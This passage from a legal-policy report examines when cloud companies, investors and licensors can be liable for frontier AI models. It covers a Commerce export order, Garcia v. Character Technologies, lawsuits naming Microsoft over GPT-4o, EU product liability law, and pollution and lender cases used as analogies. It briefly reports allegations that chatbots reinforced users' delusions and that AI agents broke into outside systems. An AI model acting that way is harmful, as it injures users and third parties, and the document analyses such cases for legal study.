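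The procedure was also disputed. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of Congress, including Obernolte and Franklin, who later proposed the FRONTIER Act, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies, and whether other developers had received similar orders. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew the order so soon that the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

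### Whether the order bound Amazon

Customers could also use Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS (2026) advertised access through Bedrock, its own service, and through a platform that Anthropic operated but AWS billed for. On the evening of the order, AWS shut off both models on Bedrock. In a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS said it did so because Anthropic had asked it to, in order to comply with the directive.

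This suggests the order did not directly bind AWS. An "is informed" letter creates a licence requirement for the person it informs, and this one went to Anthropic. But AWS would have taken a legal risk by refusing. Export law also prohibits anyone from knowingly helping with a violation or servicing an illegally exported item. If access to Claude was an export at all, AWS arguably made one each time it served a foreign customer on Bedrock, and it knew about the order.

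Amazon may also have helped cause the order. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the model with senior officials. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports calls from Amazon and at least five other companies in the day before the shutdown. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed only that governments often ask the company about security risks.

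If these reports are right, Amazon, an investor with no vote or board seat at Anthropic, affected a model's release more than any shareholder resolution could have that week. Its influence came from what it knew about the model and from officials' willingness to listen. No ownership test would detect this influence. It would also be odd to make Amazon share responsibility for a model because it had warned the government about it.

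### Who can be made to act quickly

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Officials had spent hours that morning trying and failing to persuade it to withdraw the model, according to Axios. The order worked the same day because Anthropic held the weights or could get its distributor to cut off access, and because Commerce only had to name a company, without establishing who had trained the model or who controlled whom.

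The same letter would have achieved less if Anthropic had published the weights, or if a partner had held its own copy, as Microsoft's licence from OpenAI allows. A government using an emergency power needs to know who can switch the model off now, and that may be a cloud company or a licensee that had no part in building it.

Acting quickly also had drawbacks, because Americans lost access to models that the order allowed them to use and Anthropic had no hearing beforehand. Commerce's power also depended on there being a foreign recipient. If a model had been dangerous only to Americans, and only Americans could use it, Commerce would have had no export to stop.

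### A fixed percentage or a test of direction

Export law has mostly used tests that an outsider can apply. A chip seller can look up who owns 50% of a buyer, or pay a company that keeps such records, and thousands of sellers will mostly reach the same answer. But a seller can't read the buyer's private contracts or attend its board meetings, so a test of who actually directs the buyer would leave each seller guessing, and cautious sellers would refuse harmless customers.

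Owners can avoid a fixed ownership threshold by selling just enough shares to fall below it. A listed company that sells 1% of a subsidiary to a friendly investor drops from 50% to 49% and can keep the same managers, contracts and engineers. The Affiliates Rule includes warning signs to address this, but their effectiveness depends on how carefully the seller checks for them. The rule also covers a buyer whose listed shareholder is entirely passive.

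A test based on who directs the work would cover a company that is 49% owned by its former parent but still takes orders from it. It would also cover a partner with no shares, such as a customer that pays for a training run and decides what the model should learn. Proving who directs the work takes documents and witnesses, so the test suits a later investigation better than a decision about a shipment that leaves the next day. The November rule draws on both approaches, using the location of a company's headquarters to decide who needs a licence and also requiring checks for control.

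A chip exporter has to judge a buyer it doesn't know, but the Lab already has its contract with the Cloud Company and knows who can veto its budget or its releases. An AI safety law could require both companies to disclose those terms, which would make a test of direction much easier to apply than it is for the exporter.

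## When can a partner be liable for harm from a model it did not release?

A cloud company, licensor or investor can be liable for harm from a model even if no statute defines it as a developer. The duties described so far depend on definitions such as "developer", "provider" or "exporter", and most of them apply before anything has gone wrong. Liability law mostly applies after someone has been harmed and sues. The court then asks what each defendant did and whether it contributed to the harm.

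Victims also have a practical reason to sue a partner, which may be better able to pay damages. The Lab has annual revenue of $200 million, so it might be unable to pay $1 billion, while the Cloud Company takes in that amount in about four days.

### Grounds for suing a partner

Under strict product liability, a company that makes a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, even if it was careful. The defect can be a flawed design or a missing warning. The rule also covers a component-part manufacturer, which supplies a part that another company builds into its own product.

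In many American states, strict liability for defective products also extends to distributors. A California appeal court held in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company had sold on Amazon's website. Amazon had stored and shipped the battery and taken the payment.

Negligence means causing harm through carelessness. The victim has to show that a company owed them a duty to take reasonable care and that its failure to do so caused the harm. A partner that neither designed nor released the model will usually argue that it owed the victim no such duty.

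A company aids and abets a wrong if it knows that someone else is committing the wrong and gives them substantial help. The victim has to prove the main wrong as well as the help.

Piercing the corporate veil means making shareholders pay for what their company did. They normally risk only the money they invested, although a parent company or lender can be liable for its own acts. In Florida, a court will pierce the veil only if a shareholder dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, used the corporate form for fraud or another improper purpose, and caused the injury through that misuse. Even owning all the shares does not meet this test, so the Cloud Company's non-voting 40% stake would be far from enough.

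### Google's ties to Character.AI

The most detailed American ruling on the liability of an AI company's partner is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an order that Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued on 21 May 2025. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots modelled on characters from *Game of Thrones*, and Garcia alleged that the app's design had caused his death.

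Garcia traced Google's role to before Character Technologies existed. The company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. In 2021 they asked to release it publicly, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words. According to Garcia, Shazeer and De Freitas began work on their start-up while still at Google. They left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later.

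In May 2023 Google agreed to supply the start-up with cloud services, including specialised chips, in exchange for a convertible note. In August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's language model. Google rehired both founders, hired several other key employees and gave up its note.

The licence-and-hire deal can't have contributed to Setzer's death, because it came five months later. It also moved technology from the start-up to Google. Garcia's case against Google therefore rested mainly on where the model had come from and on the earlier cloud contract.

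### Why the component-part claim survived

Google asked Conway to dismiss the claims against it. It argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google component in it, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to aiding and abetting. At this stage, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could plausibly make the defendant liable.

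Under the Florida rule that Conway applied, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. The maker of a sound part is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Conway first rejected a broad version of Garcia's claim. Google had made some of the technology behind LaMDA public, and she ruled that Google had not supplied a component if the start-up had merely used similar technology. She relied on a generic-drug case in which the court refused to treat one company's label as a "component" of another company's drug just because the other company had copied the label. This reasoning should protect a lab that publishes a paper about its methods, but it gives less protection to a lab that publishes its weights, because another company can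 build those directly into a product.

But Garcia also alleged that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. If so, Google supplied an actual part of the product. She also alleged that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. Conway accepted that this level of involvement supported the claim that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

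She contrasted this with a case in which a supplier had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. The court held that this alone was not substantial participation in integrating the seats into the cars. Suppliers design most components to work inside a finished product, so ordinary cooperation can't be enough to make them liable for the whole product.

Garcia alleged that the model was defective because its human-like manner led her son to read too much into its words. Google's employees had warned about a similar problem.

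Conway's reasoning combines the model and the computing capacity used to run it, which a court could treat as separate contributions. The alleged defect was in how the model talked. The chips only ran the model and would have run a safer one just as well. The cloud contract strengthened Garcia's claim because she had also alleged that the model came from Google. A cloud company that supplied only computing capacity could argue that it did not contribute to the defect or integrate anything into the app's design.

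### Aiding and abetting, and the Twitter case

For the second claim, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew about the start-up's wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Conway cited cases in which banks that overlooked warning signs of fraud on their customers' accounts were not liable for aiding it.

Conway found that, if Garcia's allegations were true, Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference that Google knew the start-up was distributing a defective product. That is a large inference, because knowing the risks of one model in 2021 is different from knowing the risks of a successor two years later. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman pointed out that Google might have had evidence that either company had since dealt with the dangers. Conway could not consider such evidence on a motion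 to dismiss.

Google also argued that nobody can aid and abet a product liability violation, since strict liability doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Conway disagreed because a helper may know about a defect even though strict liability doesn't require the maker to know about it.

The claim also required substantial help, and on this point Google relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). In that case, the US Supreme Court held that the Islamic State's use of Twitter, Facebook and Google's platforms was not enough to show that the companies had aided and abetted its attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The companies had offered the group the same services and recommendation algorithms as everyone else.

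Conway considered Google's cloud services different because they were available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had adapted them to the start-up's needs. She also noted Garcia's allegations about how much Google had helped, for how long, and how close the two companies were.

If other courts follow her, cloud companies that supply frontier labs will find it hard to describe their services as routine, because labs rent training capacity under large, individually negotiated contracts. Most claims would then depend on what the supplier knew.

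### What the court never decided

Conway's reasoning on negligence is harder to apply to a partner. She held that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had created a foreseeable risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public" and were in a position to control that risk. But she treated the defendants as a group and did not explain how Google, which denied distributing the app, could have controlled the risk. Garcia would eventually have needed evidence about Google specifically to prove that it was negligent.

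In the order, Conway discussed piercing the veil only for the founders, because Garcia needed that theory to sue them in Florida. Garcia alleged that their return to Google had left behind "a shell of a company." Conway neither accepted nor rejected the theory and gave Garcia time to collect evidence.

It is also uncertain how far product liability applies to chatbots. American courts disagree about whether online platforms are products. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, a holding that might have blocked the claims.

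Goldman worried that the component-part ruling could make a company that supplies a language model strictly liable for any harm from any product built on it. Model makers might respond by offering only their own products and refusing to let others adapt their models. His concern is strongest where the supplier does not know what its customer will build, and weaker where the model itself is defective, because suppliers of faulty brakes or batteries already face strict liability.

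In July 2025, the judge refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties settled before trial, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 cited in a CNN report by Clare Duffy. The filing covered Google and the founders as well as Character Technologies. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available.

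The court dismissed Garcia's case and allowed 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury considered whether Google supplied any part of the model, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her order is one trial judge's view of allegations that Google disputed, and other courts do not have to follow it.

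### The claims against Microsoft over GPT-4o

A partner's role in approving a release is at issue in a lawsuit filed in December 2025. That August, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. A bank acting as Adams's executor sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and some OpenAI employees and investors, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's delusions and persuaded him that his mother was conspiring against him.

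The bank alleges that Altman overrode his safety team's objections to launch GPT-4o early. It also alleges that Microsoft approved the model's release in 2024 "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated" (Fortune, 2025). In its complaint, the bank says Microsoft "directly benefited" from GPT-4o, endorsed it and helped bring it to market (Insurance Journal, 2025).

The allegation that Microsoft benefited adds little, because every investor hopes to benefit from a company's products. If Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut testing short, the bank would have evidence of both an act and knowledge. Approval would probably have gone through the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. The public evidence supports much less than the bank alleges. Insurance Journal notes that OpenAI thanked Microsoft's Bing and safety teams "for their partnership on safe deployment"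 in its published safety report on GPT-4o. This shows that Microsoft staff took part in the work, but not that anyone at Microsoft could have stopped the launch or knew how long the tests had lasted.

Microsoft did not immediately respond to Fortune when the bank sued. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and told Courthouse News that it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

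No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Microsoft can be liable. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that the Adams case has since joined them. By July, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to double to at least 50, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

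Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate case in federal court. Courthouse News reported that the judge there refused to wait for the state court because he doubted its decision would settle everything. The two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same launch.

### Which partners plaintiffs choose to sue

Other plaintiffs have used the same theory against Microsoft. Rita Chesterton, a Pennsylvania woman who alleges that ChatGPT caused her a severe mental health crisis, sued OpenAI, Microsoft and ten unidentified investors in March 2026 (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). Microsoft declined to comment.

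Some plaintiffs with similar claims do not sue Microsoft. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week, but it names only Altman and OpenAI companies as defendants. Plaintiffs who also sue a partner must prove more facts, against a company that can afford years of litigation.

Chesterton's law firm chose defendants differently in a later case. In November 2026, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accused five AI companies of unlawful business practices after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI, including the OpenAI Foundation, which legally controls OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not defendants. The suit seeks court orders instead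 of damages, so a defendant's wealth matters less than its ability to change how the agents work.

An unrelated case has gone further in testing what an AI investor knew. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by becoming a business, and that Microsoft had knowingly helped. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of his claims against Microsoft but sent the aiding-and-abetting claim to trial, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that she found enough evidence of Microsoft's "actual knowledge" for a jury to consider.

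That ruling went further than Conway's in that it was based on evidence and not just allegations. But the alleged wrong concerned promises to a donor. An investor will usually know that a lab is changing its legal form, because the change affects the investor's shares, but may know much less about a defect in one of the lab's models.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether a company sells it as a download or as a cloud service. American courts are still divided on this question. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and each member state has to write its rules into national law. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to earlier products, but a substantial update can bring an older model under the new rules.

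The Directive imposes strict liability on several companies at once:

| Role | When the company is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | It develops a defective product, has one made, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on the product |
| Component maker | Its defective component makes the product defective, and the manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration |
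| Substantial modifier | It substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |

The AI Act usually identifies one provider for each model, but under EU product liability law, several companies can be liable for the same harm. If an assistant that Apple sold in Europe contained a defective Google model, Apple could be liable as manufacturer and Google as component maker. A victim would not have to find out which company had trained the model.

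When two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the full amount from either. Suppose a court awards €10 million against the Lab and a component maker, and the Lab can pay only €2 million. The component maker has to pay the other €8 million and can then try to recover a share from the Lab. The two companies can agree in advance how to divide the cost, but they can't use a contract to limit what they owe the victim.

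A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. The Commission's one-third compute rule for AI models does not apply. A company that removed a model's safety training with very little compute could therefore be liable as a manufacturer under the Directive without being a provider under the AI Act. It would escape liability only if the defect was in a part of the product that its changes had not affected.

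The phrase "outside the original manufacturer's control" complicates this because, under the Directive, a manufacturer keeps control over changes that it authorises or consents to. If the Lab licensed its weights to the Modifier specifically for retraining, a victim could argue that the Lab had authorised the changes and remained liable for the result. The Lab would answer that permission to retrain is not consent to every change.

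The Directive is narrower than the Florida rule in one respect, because a component maker is liable only if the component itself is defective, not merely for helping to integrate a sound one. A component maker also has a defence if the defect came from the finished product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. A lab that sold a sound general-purpose model would therefore have a defence if its customer designed a dangerous product around it.

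The Directive could help victims see contracts that are normally secret. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or its effects if the claimant shows that they are likely but the case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove them.

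Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they did not use for work. A hospital could not use it to claim for records that an AI agent deleted. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so a European claim that a partner was careless, or knowingly helped someone else commit a legal wrong, still depends on each country's law.

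### Liability clauses in Congress

Two American proposals would create federal liability for AI, but neither has become law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced one of them, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products nationwide, so a developer could no longer argue that a chatbot is only a service. Victims could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect.

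The bill also covers deployers, meaning companies that use or operate an AI system. A deployer would be liable as though it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. This would probably apply to the Modifier. The Cloud Company might be a deployer if it ran the Lab's model for its own customers, but it would not be liable as a developer just for running an unchanged copy. The bill would not make a company liable for owning shares in a developer.

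The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft outlined in November 2026, would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This suits cases in which an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer, because the stranger never bought the product and might find it hard to show which design choice was defective.

The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to hold a company liable for changing a model, while the SAFE AI Act would focus liability on the developer. If one company is clearly liable, victims don't have to argue about who did what, but this helps them less if that company, like the Lab, might be unable to pay. A liability rule for developers alone would therefore work better if it also required them to carry insurance.

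The effect of a new federal law would also depend on whether it left existing claims in place. If it replaced them, a victim might gain an easier claim against the developer but lose an aiding-and-abetting claim against a partner. If it left them in place, the victim could bring both.

### The Cloud Company as a defendant

Suppose a design defect in the Lab's model leads to a user's death, and the family sues both the Lab and the Cloud Company. On the original facts, the Cloud Company supplied chips, owns a non-voting 40% stake in the Lab and has an observer on its board.

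| Ground | On the original facts | What would make the claim stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Component part | Weak, because the chips worked and the Cloud Company built no part of the model | It supplied model code or a safety filter that proved defective |
| Distribution | No claim, because it sold nothing to the user | It sold access to the model and took the payment |
| Negligence | Weak, because the Lab controlled testing and release | It managed the user's account and ignored clear signs of danger |
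| Aiding and abetting | The help may be substantial, but there is no evidence of knowledge | It knew about the defect and kept supplying capacity |
| Piercing the veil | Very weak, because it does not dominate the Lab | It ran the Lab as an empty shell to avoid paying victims |
| EU Directive | Weak, because it supplied no defective component | It imported the model into the EU |

The 40% stake matters little to any of these claims. It could help show how close the companies were, as Google's ties did in Garcia's case, but the Cloud Company could still be liable for what it had already done even if it sold all its shares.

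The board observer may matter more. Suppose the observer attends a meeting at which the Lab's staff report that the model encourages suicidal users, and the directors decide to launch it anyway. If the Cloud Company then adds capacity for the launch, the family could plausibly allege both actual knowledge and tailored help. The observer's lack of a vote would not be a defence, because aiding and abetting doesn't require a power to decide.

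Selling the model would create a different risk for the Cloud Company. If it listed the model in its marketplace, the family could rely on cases like *Bolger*, provided the court treated the model as a product. The Cloud Company would reply that it had never handled a physical item and that the Lab had designed everything the user saw. That argument would be weaker in Europe. If the Cloud Company's European subsidiary was the first to place the American Lab's model on the EU market, the subsidiary could be liable as the importer, even if it knew nothing about the defect.

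## Does taking part in safety decisions make a partner liable?

If the Cloud Company's board observer hears that the Lab's model is dangerous, the Cloud Company becomes easier to sue. It could reduce that risk by telling the observer to skip any discussion of safety. Any rule that bases liability on involvement or knowledge lets a partner protect itself in this way. But if liability depended only on ownership or legal control, a partner with no votes could direct the Lab's releases without being liable for the results.

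Courts have dealt with this question in cases about polluted factories, oil tankers and bank loans. None of these cases concerned AI, and some depended on a pollution statute that doesn't apply to software, but they show where judges have drawn the line between ordinary oversight and taking part. Economists also measured how companies' behaviour changed after one of the rulings.

### Operating the plant

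The American law known as Superfund, or CERCLA, makes anyone who "owned or operated" a polluted site pay to clean it up. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court decided when a parent company counts as the operator of its subsidiary's plant. The parent, then called CPC, owned a chemical company in Michigan from 1965 to 1972. State officials later found thousands of leaking and exploding drums of waste at the plant.

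The trial judge held CPC liable, mainly because it owned all of the subsidiary and had put its own executives on the subsidiary's board and in senior jobs. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. Under its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the test is whether the parent ran the plant, not whether it ran the subsidiary. To count as an operator, a company must manage or direct work that specifically concerns pollution, such as waste disposal or compliance with environmental rules.

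A parent can therefore monitor a subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming an operator. Sharing directors usually doesn't make the parent liable either, because courts presume that a person who serves both companies acts for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business. The parent becomes liable if its own agent goes well beyond normal oversight and manages the plant's activities.

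G.R.D. Williams, CPC's director of environmental affairs, was the borderline figure. Williams had no position at the subsidiary but issued directives about how it should respond to regulators. The Supreme Court thought this was enough to send the case back to the trial court, which decided in 2001 that Williams's work had not made CPC an operator. CPC won, but only after years of argument about that work. The government would have had a weaker case if CPC had left environmental problems entirely to the subsidiary.

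Directing an AI model's training, testing or release is the nearest equivalent of operating the plant. By this reasoning, the Cloud Company could read the Lab's test results and question its safety budget without becoming responsible for the model. The Cloud Company's risk of liability would be greater if its own staff told the Lab's engineers which tests to drop.

### Doing a safety job carelessly

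American law does not usually require a company to protect strangers from someone else's product, but a company that volunteers to do so must take reasonable care. The standard statement of this rule is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that many state courts follow. It applies when a company undertakes a service for another and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. If the company does the job carelessly and someone suffers physical harm as a result, the victim can sue if at least one of three conditions holds:

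- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The company had taken over a duty that the other company owed to the victim.
- The harm happened because the other company or the victim relied on the work.

Suppose the Cloud Company offers to test whether the Lab's model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the Lab closes its own biology team. The Cloud Company's testers skip half the tests and miss the danger, and people die in an attack planned with the model. The victims' families could argue that the Lab relied on the Cloud Company's testing. This argument would be much weaker if the Lab had kept its team and run every test itself. The families may also struggle to show that the poor testing increased the risk, because courts often hold that failing to discover an existing danger does not increase it.

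The duty covers only the task a company took on. A company that agreed to test only for biological dangers would not be liable for a cyberattack. The rule also covers only physical harm, so a business that lost money when an AI agent shut down its website would need another basis for its claim.

A French case shows that a company can be punished for carelessness in a safety check it chose to make. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany and spilled roughly 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The oil company Total had hired the ship through a subsidiary, but neither owned nor managed it. Total had accepted the *Erika* under its voluntary programme for inspecting tankers before using them. The French courts found that Total had been careless in these checks, and in 2012 France's highest court upheld its criminal conviction and a fine of €375,000.

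An international treaty normally directs compensation claims to a ship's registered owner and protects the company that hired the ship. The court held that Total, which had hired the tanker, had lost this protection by acting recklessly, so it was liable for compensation as well. The court criticised Total's inspection of the tanker, and it could not have made that criticism of a competitor that never inspected tankers.

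### Parents that supervise

English law gives a parent company even more reason to be careful about what it promises. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambians who lived near a copper mine sued the mine's owner and its British parent, Vedanta, alleging that the mine had repeatedly discharged toxic waste into their rivers. The UK Supreme Court let the case go ahead in England, holding that a parent could owe a duty of care to people harmed by its subsidiary.

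Lord Briggs, who wrote the judgment, said there was "nothing special or conclusive" about being a parent. Whether a parent owes a duty depends on how far it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant work. Issuing a safety policy for the whole group might not create a duty by itself, but training staff in it and enforcing it could. A parent could also owe a duty if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries and then failed to do so.

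Two years later, the UK Supreme Court applied these principles to oil spills in Nigeria in *Okpabi and others v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another* (2021). The claimants relied on Shell's mandatory safety standards, its monthly reports from the Nigerian subsidiary and executive pay that depended partly on the subsidiary's record. Lord Hamblen explained that legal control was only a starting point, because a subsidiary can keep formal control of its work while letting people from the parent manage part of it.

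These judgments decided only that the claims were arguable. Vedanta later settled without admitting liability, so no court decided in that case how much supervision is enough to create liability. The UK Supreme Court stressed that internal documents would be essential evidence, and the claimants in *Okpabi* had obtained only two of the most important ones. A victim of an AI model would have the same difficulty finding out what happened in a joint safety review.

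The reasoning could extend to a partner that is not a parent, since the court relied on ordinary negligence principles. Opinio Juris' *Implication of UK Supreme Court decision in Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019) considers what the decision might mean for supply chains. If the Cloud Company's engineers helped to manage the Lab's testing, its lack of votes would not be a complete defence. Public statements could matter too. Microsoft said in its 2023 policy paper that a joint board with OpenAI reviewed models before release, and a claimant in England could cite that statement even if the board had done little.

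Robert McCorquodale was a barrister for two campaign groups in *Vedanta*. In *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (Cambridge University Press, 2019), he warned that some companies might try to escape a duty of care by not setting proper environmental and human rights standards for their groups. He gave no example of a company that had done so.

### The lenders' revolt

The Cloud Company is more like a lender than a parent company, because a lender can strongly influence a business without owning it. Superfund exempts a lender that holds a site as security for a loan, as long as it does not participate in managing the site. In *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp.* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit interpreted that condition very strictly.

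Fleet had lent money to a cloth-printing company in Georgia. After the company failed, inspectors found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos. The government spent nearly $400,000 dealing with them and sued Fleet. It alleged that Fleet had decided when to lay off workers, set the price of surplus stock and controlled access to the building as the company wound down.

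These allegations might have been enough under a narrower rule, but the court adopted a broader one. It held that a lender could be liable without making any decision about hazardous waste, if its part in the company's financial management was broad enough to show a "capacity to influence" how the company treated that waste. A lender could still monitor the business and make occasional financial decisions to protect its loan without becoming liable.

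Fleet's lawyer told the judges that if Fleet repaired a hole in the factory's roof, it would open a "pandora's box" of liability for the asbestos and anything else underneath. The safest course for a lender would then be not to repair the hole.

The judges called such concerns "unfounded". They expected lenders to inspect a borrower's waste systems before lending and to charge more for a risky loan, which would give the borrower a reason to improve those systems. They also argued that a lender already involved enough to be liable would want to fix any waste problem, since ignoring it would no longer protect the lender.

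Lenders were not persuaded, and the ruling "stirred the financial community", according to *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1993), a later decision in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia. Another federal appeals court held in 1990 that a creditor had to take some actual part in management to be liable, and that an unused power to do so was not enough. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to reassure lenders with a rule, but a court struck it down in 1994 because the agency had no authority to decide who was liable.

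Two years later, Congress settled the question with the *Asset Conservation, Lender Liability, and Deposit Insurance Protection Act of 1996*. Under the Act, a lender loses its protection from liability only if it actually participates in management. The ability to influence management, or an unused right of control, is not enough. A lender may inspect a site, demand a clean-up and enforce environmental promises in the loan contract. It loses its protection if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or runs the site as a manager would. *Federal Law Clarification of Lender Liability* (Smith, 2000) described the reform as the culmination of fifteen years of uncertainty.

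### What happened to pollution after Bestfoods

The *Bestfoods* ruling also let economists study what happens when parent companies face less risk of liability. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent was an operator. In some regions, courts held a parent liable if it controlled a subsidiary or merely could have, while in the rest they did so only if it had abused the corporate form. *Bestfoods* replaced both approaches, so it greatly reduced parents' risk in the first group of regions and changed much less in the second.

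Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the EPA's records of toxic emissions to compare factories in the two groups between 1994 and 2003. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. For example, if emissions rose by 2% where parents had gained protection and fell by 4% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be six percentage points. Their main tests compared factories with the same parent and factories that used the same chemicals, which helps to rule out other causes.

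They found that ground pollution, the main target of Superfund, rose by about 5–9% at factories whose parents had gained protection. Factories without a parent showed no such increase, as one would expect if the ruling caused it. At the factories with protected parents, pollution-reducing improvements to production processes became 15–17% less common, while output and employment barely changed. These factories seem to have polluted more because they spent less on prevention, not because they produced more.

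The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with poor credit scores. This fits the explanation, because a parent's liability matters most when the subsidiary can't pay for its clean-up. But Akey and Appel caution that these subsidiaries also differed in other ways.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Nearly 85% of the records showed no ground pollution, and percentage estimates can be unreliable with so many zeros. But the rise also appeared among factories that were already polluting the ground in 1997, so the zeros alone are unlikely to have produced the result. *Bestfoods* also slightly widened parents' liability in the comparison regions, so a small part of the gap could come from factories there becoming cleaner. In a summary of their work, Akey and Appel (2019) acknowledged that they could not calculate whether society as a whole had gained or lost.

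### Do supervisors actually withdraw?

The pollution study offers some indirect evidence here. Pollution rose after the Supreme Court removed the older, broader liability tests, so fear of liability had probably done more to encourage prevention than to discourage oversight. If the tests had mainly discouraged parent companies from overseeing their subsidiaries, pollution should have fallen.

But that result may not apply to a cloud partner. The parents in the study held at least half of their subsidiaries' voting shares. Under a test based on the ability to control, such a parent could be liable even if it never visited the factory, so it gained little by staying uninvolved. The Cloud Company has no votes, and if its only risk of liability came from reviewing safety tests, it could remove that risk by ending the reviews.

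Akey and Appel did not measure supervision, so parent companies may also have supervised less after *Bestfoods*, which made hands-on environmental work the main way to become liable. Some of the fall in prevention could have come from parents keeping specialists like Williams away from their factories. But lower spending seems a more likely cause. The decline was in changes to equipment and processes, which often need capital, and not in routine practices such as record-keeping, which an environmental adviser could easily influence.

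Lenders seem to have withdrawn in a different way. Banks told Congress they were refusing loans to businesses with a pollution risk, such as petrol stations and dry cleaners. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because refusing the loan was the only sure way to avoid liability under a test based on capacity to influence.

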